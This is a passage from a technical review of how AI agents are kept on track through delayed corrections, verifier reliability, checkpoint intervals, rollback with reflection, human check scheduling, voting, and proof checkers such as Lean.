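A controller that knows a and remembers its own corrections can avoid this limit by calculating the current error from the old one. It must still check more often than it would without the delay, because the error keeps growing until the message arrives. With D/r = 100, a delay of five steps shortens the longest interval between checks from 48 steps to 43 when a = 1.1, and from 11 to 6 when a = 1.5.

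In the first of two experiments on how delay affects language models, Itkin had agents from six models estimate the answers to eight numerical questions. The agents were prompted to follow corrections of strength 0.5, which a program calculated from the true answers. With a delay of five steps, the average estimate went clearly above and clearly below the truth in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. With no delay, this happened in at most 4% of runs. The agents therefore followed an unstable correction rule closely enough to reproduce its swings. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary verifiers follow such a rule, and its runs were too short to show whether the swings would last.

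The second experiment was closer to ordinary verification. Three agents discussed each of 400 factual questions with four simulated peers that always gave wrong answers. A verifier, the same model with access to reference text, commented either immediately or five rounds late. On one set of questions, the share of correct answers was 59.8% without the delay and 61.2% with it. On the other, it was 78.1% without the delay and 79.1% with it. Both differences were within the margin of error. The agents declined to answer so often that Itkin couldn't tell whether the delay made mistakes fluctuate more or less. The study covers one model and one length of delay, so it neither confirms nor rules out the predicted instability.

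The type of correction may also matter. If "Your total is 10 too high" arrives after the agent has already fixed the total, the agent may subtract 10 again. A correction that states the right answer, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra", is just as useful five rounds later. Feedback on factual questions is mostly of this type, whereas the program in the first experiment based its corrections on old errors. A coding agent could receive either type. A late test report might lead it to fix the same bug twice, but it could avoid this if the report included the version of the code tested.

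### Applying the limits to agents

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model adjusts the settings of a fast conventional controller. They treat the model's response time as a delay, failed calls as lost messages and hallucinations as disturbances of limited size. They argue that the whole system should stay near its target if the controller can tolerate such disturbances. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", and name the lack of stability proofs as the field's main open problem. The assumption that the disturbances are limited in size is also doubtful for an agent with broad access, since a single wrong command can delete a database.

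No one has measured an agent's entropy rate, so we can't calculate how many bits of correction a coding agent needs per step. These rates are very hard to compute even for systems with known equations. Entropy could also be the wrong quantity to measure, because it includes every noticeable difference between runs, even differences between programs that both work.

The counting argument carries over better because it doesn't require a distance between states. A pass-or-fail test provides at most one bit of information. If it passes 99% of the time, it provides about 0.08 bits on average, because the result is so predictable. Finding one bad change among 1,000 takes about ten bits, or ten tests that each rule out half of the remaining changes. An agent may need fewer tests if it can work out the likely cause by reading the code.

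These figures are lower limits because the theorems assume a controller that interprets every message correctly and acts on it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents rarely acted on evidence of their mistakes. A detailed error log contains far more than ten bits, but it doesn't help an agent that reads it and doesn't change its plan.

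## Checkpoints, verification and rollback in agents

An agent that ignores a warning may still finish its task if the software around it intervenes. The software can save the state periodically (a checkpoint), have a verifier judge the work, and return the run to the last good save if the work is wrong (a rollback). The verifier can be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. A numerical solver does much the same when it rejects a step. The best interval between checks balances the resources spent on checking against the amount of work to redo after a rollback.

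### The best distance between checkpoints

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate this interval for errors that stay hidden until a check finds them. They assume that each step independently goes wrong with probability ε and that one wrong step spoils the steps after it. After every k steps, a perfect verifier checks the result, which takes as much work as c steps. If the check fails, the agent repeats all k steps.

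1. Each attempt costs k + c.
2. It succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k. If β stands for −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when errors are rare, this equals e^(−βk).
3. The agent needs e^(βk) attempts on average, so the segment costs (k + c)e^(βk).
4. The cost per useful step is therefore (1 + c/k)e^(βk).

This cost is lowest when k² + ck = c/β, which gives

k = (√(c² + 4c/β) − c)/2

When checks take little work and errors are rare, the best number of steps between checks is close to √(c/β). For example, if a check takes as much work as four steps (c = 4) and β is 0.01, the approximation gives 20 steps and the exact formula gives 18.

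| Steps between checks | Chance that a segment is right | Cost per useful step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 5.05 |
| 5 | 95% | 1.89 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.55 |
| 18 | 84% | 1.46 |
| 40 | 67% | 1.64 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.83 |

Any interval from 10 to 30 steps keeps the total work within 6% of the minimum, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough. With a check only at the end, a 1,000-step task would need about 22,000 attempts, or 22 million steps, compared with the equivalent of about 1,470 steps if the agent checks every 20. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes still needs checks about half as often.

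The formula assumes that a check takes the same effort however many steps it covers. This is roughly true of a test suite, but not of a reviewer who reads every step. If the effort is proportional to k, checking less often saves nothing, so the best interval is one step. In a system that amplifies errors, checks must also come before the error exceeds the tolerance, however much effort they take.

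Engineers who run large computers have long used a similar formula, the Young–Daly rule. It sets the time between saves at √(2δM), where δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. The 2 appears because a crash stops the work at once and so wastes half an interval on average, whereas a hidden error wastes the whole interval. With a δ of 4 steps and an M of 100, the best interval is about 28 steps for crashes, compared with about 20 for hidden errors.

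Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies the rule to training a language model on a cluster of 504 GPUs. A save took about 18 seconds and runs ended abnormally every 56.2 hours on average, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. For most of the training, the actual interval was 2 hours 13 minutes. At that interval, saves and lost progress took up 2.2% of training time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval.

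Zhao and colleagues tested their own formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, and without checks it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. The researchers then used a program as a perfect verifier and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 extra steps. They predicted that, of the intervals they tested, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would give the lowest average total, and the measurements agreed. On 100 new chains with a check every four steps, only one failed, and the average total matched the forecast of 25.2 steps. But the verifier could calculate the right answer directly, which is rarely possible in real work.

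### When the verifier misses errors

Suppose the verifier misses a tenth of the faulty segments and nothing later catches them. In a 1,000-step task with a 1% error rate, about ten errors occur and about one gets through. The chance of a correct final result is between 30% and 37% for any checking interval from 1 to 40 steps. More frequent checks barely help because each error still has only one chance of being detected. Adding a second verifier that independently misses a tenth of the faulty segments would raise the chance of a correct result to about 90%.

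For checks on single steps, suppose a verifier accepts a wrong step with probability p_a and rejects a right one with probability p_r. If t independent checks all accept a step, the odds that it is wrong are

ε/(1 − ε) × (p_a/(1 − p_r))^t

With ε at 1%, p_a at 10% and p_r at 5%, the odds of an error fall from 1 in 99 to about 1 in 940 after one check and 1 in 8,900 after two. The second reduction requires the checks to fail independently. If a model misses the same tenth of errors every time, a second check will catch no more errors and will only reject more correct work.

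A missed error also corrupts any checkpoint saved after it. If the agent that built a website in the wrong folder had saved its state at step 10, a rollback would have returned it to the wrong folder. If the agent keeps several old checkpoints, it can return to one saved before the error once a later check reveals the problem.

Unreliable checks that take little work can still be useful alongside a strict one. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, 5% of steps go wrong, an unreliable check takes as much work as 0.2 steps, and a perfect check takes as much as 2. Using the perfect check alone requires at least 1.81 steps of work per useful step. Running two unreliable checks on every step lowers this to 1.63, but up to 5% of 1,020-step runs still fail. Running one unreliable check on every step and a perfect check every 51 steps lowers it to 1.41 and leaves no errors in the result.

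### When a retry repeats the mistake

At the same average error rate, rollback repeats less work when errors arrive in bursts, because the agent can clear several errors by repeating one segment. Errors that recur on every attempt increase the repeated work. If every segment has a 50% chance of success, the agent needs two attempts per segment on average. If half the segments have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, it needs 5.6, although the average chance is still 50%. If the agent can never get some segment right, it retries forever. Even in the arithmetic test, GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another.

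A retry is more likely to go differently if the agent has a record of why the last attempt failed, but an ordinary rollback erases that record along with the rest of the context. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores the environment and the context but keeps a written memory outside the checkpoint. The same model acts as both agent and reviewer. The reviewer examines the run when the agent requests a rollback, and otherwise every four to eight steps. If it decides to roll back, it identifies the stretch of the run that probably caused the failure and picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch that avoids the problem.

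The memory records the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It leaves out the current state, because the rollback has just changed it. In a household game, for example, the agent could remember that the key was in the drawer, but not that it is holding the key.

Yu and colleagues tested their method with three models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a text game of science experiments) and GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants). Each model's average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than with the best competing method, and the new method came first in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was GAIA with the strongest model, where a method that only wrote reflections did 2 points better, perhaps because the 24-step limit left little time for a second attempt.

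Rollback and reflection improved success rates much more together than separately. On ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time without either, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with reflection alone and 76.8% with both. Rollback can also hurt performance. GA-Rollback, an older method, rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for the newer method, and succeeded only 53.5% of the time. Each unnecessary rollback discards good work, which may partly explain the lower success rate.

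### Asking a person to check

When a person is the verifier, that person's time is a large part of the resources verification uses. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents. Most looked at the result first and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. This keeps the correct steps before the mistake, unlike a rollback to the last checkpoint.

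Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a scheduler. It takes each step's chance of success and the time needed for each part of the routine, then works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the expected total time.

In a second study, 48 people supervised simulated agents on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The scheduled checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

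Every run in that comparison contained a mistake. At the error rates the scheduler assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and extra checks would only slow those down. The average saving in practice would therefore probably be smaller. People also missed a mistake in 5 of the 40 runs in the first study.

### Saving state during training

Agents in training lose work when the computers that run them crash. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files, running programs and conversation together. If they were saved separately, the restored conversation could include an edit that is missing from the restored file.

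After each action, Belayer saves if the expected loss from a crash is at least as large as the expected delay from saving. The expected loss is the chance of a crash multiplied by the time it would take to redo the work since the last save. The environment is idle while the model writes its next response, so the expected delay is only the time the save would still need after the response is finished. For example, with a 1% chance of a crash and 200 seconds of work at risk, Belayer saves if the expected delay is at most 2 seconds.

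When the researchers made 1% of steps crash, this stage of training took 48.7% longer if each affected run restarted from the beginning, and 1.5% longer with Belayer. A separate test at the same crash rate compared Belayer with checkpointing at fixed intervals.

| When the system saves | Extra time with slow disks | Extra time with fast disks |
|---|---|---|
| After every action | 277% | 12.5% |
| After every third action | 44% | 6.3% |
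| When Belayer's rule favours it | 22% | 2.1% |

Belayer saved 46 times with the slow disks and 179 times with the fast ones, so no single interval would have suited both. However, it handles only crashes, and if the agent has made a mistake, Belayer will save that too.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) relied on voting instead of a verifier. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models at the time rarely got beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

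Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a model for each move, with only the information needed for that move. It repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that the right answer wins is

P(right) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table shows the results when each vote is right 99% of the time.

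| Required lead | Average votes per move | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | almost zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,800 | almost zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the winning margin makes errors 99 times rarer, so the number of votes per move only has to grow with the logarithm of the task's length. MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without error using relatively small models that had no special training in reasoning. With a perfect verifier, it would need even fewer calls, about 1.01 attempts per move plus the checks.

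The calculation assumes that votes are independent and that, at every step, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any other. If the model chose a particular wrong move 60% of the time in even one arrangement of the disks, that move would win the vote 84% of the time with a required lead of 4, and more often with a larger lead. MAKER discards badly formatted answers because a formatting error can signal faulty reasoning that several votes might share.

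The puzzle also suits this method unusually well because it is already divided into small steps, and two answers agree only if they name exactly the same move. In programming, different code can solve the same problem, so the system would have to work out which answers are equivalent before counting votes. A model that sees only the current state also can't tell whether an earlier step was wrong, which *LEAD* calls the no-recovery bottleneck.

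Stronger models may gain less from dividing a task so finely. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each problem depended on the previous answer. The model got 65 of 70 final answers right when it solved a whole chain in one call, and all 70 when it solved the problems one at a time with a verifier.

### Long projects with a proof checker

A proof checker such as Lean, which checks every logical step of a proof written in its language, is the closest thing to a perfect verifier in real work. In 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2. Dozens of agents running on its model Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. They proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500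 of them.

Each theorem that Lean accepts works as a verified checkpoint. Other agents can build on it, and a failed proof elsewhere doesn't damage it. Several early attempts at the whole project failed, but work from them makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting routine code.

Those attempts failed even though the agents were using Lean, because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Lean could reject a wrong proof, but it couldn't determine which theorem the agents should prove next. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that maintains a graph of which theorems depend on which. The graph lets people and agents work on different parts in parallel, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform. A person also gave occasional instructions about priorities.

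Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. A separate program therefore compared the final statement with the version in Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. Lean also accepts placeholders for unfinished parts of a proof, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that none remain.

In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers ran agents on three personal Claude subscriptions. The agents worked entirely through Prove2Me and took three days to produce a computer-checked proof of Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

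The Fermat project shows that agents can work for 11 days without accumulating logical errors if a strict verifier checks every result. Most work has no such verifier. A test suite covers only the cases its authors thought of, and no program can certify that a business plan is sound.

### What rollback can't undo

Rollback restores only what the checkpoint contains, so it can't recall a payment or a message. An agent's work should therefore be checked immediately before an irreversible action, even if the formula for the best interval would put the next check later. If a payment has a 1% chance of going to the wrong account, and recovering from that would take the equivalent of 10,000 steps, the expected loss is 100 steps. A check that takes four steps is then worthwhile even if it catches only one such mistake in 20. Alternatively, the agent can queue payments and messages until the next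 check passes, so that a rollback can still cancel them.

A checkpoint saved after the agent made a faulty plan also contains the plan. This is one reason why restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. A written reflection or a checkpoint from before the plan may help. If the mistake is in the task description, every checkpoint contains it, and the agent needs a corrected description before it tries again.
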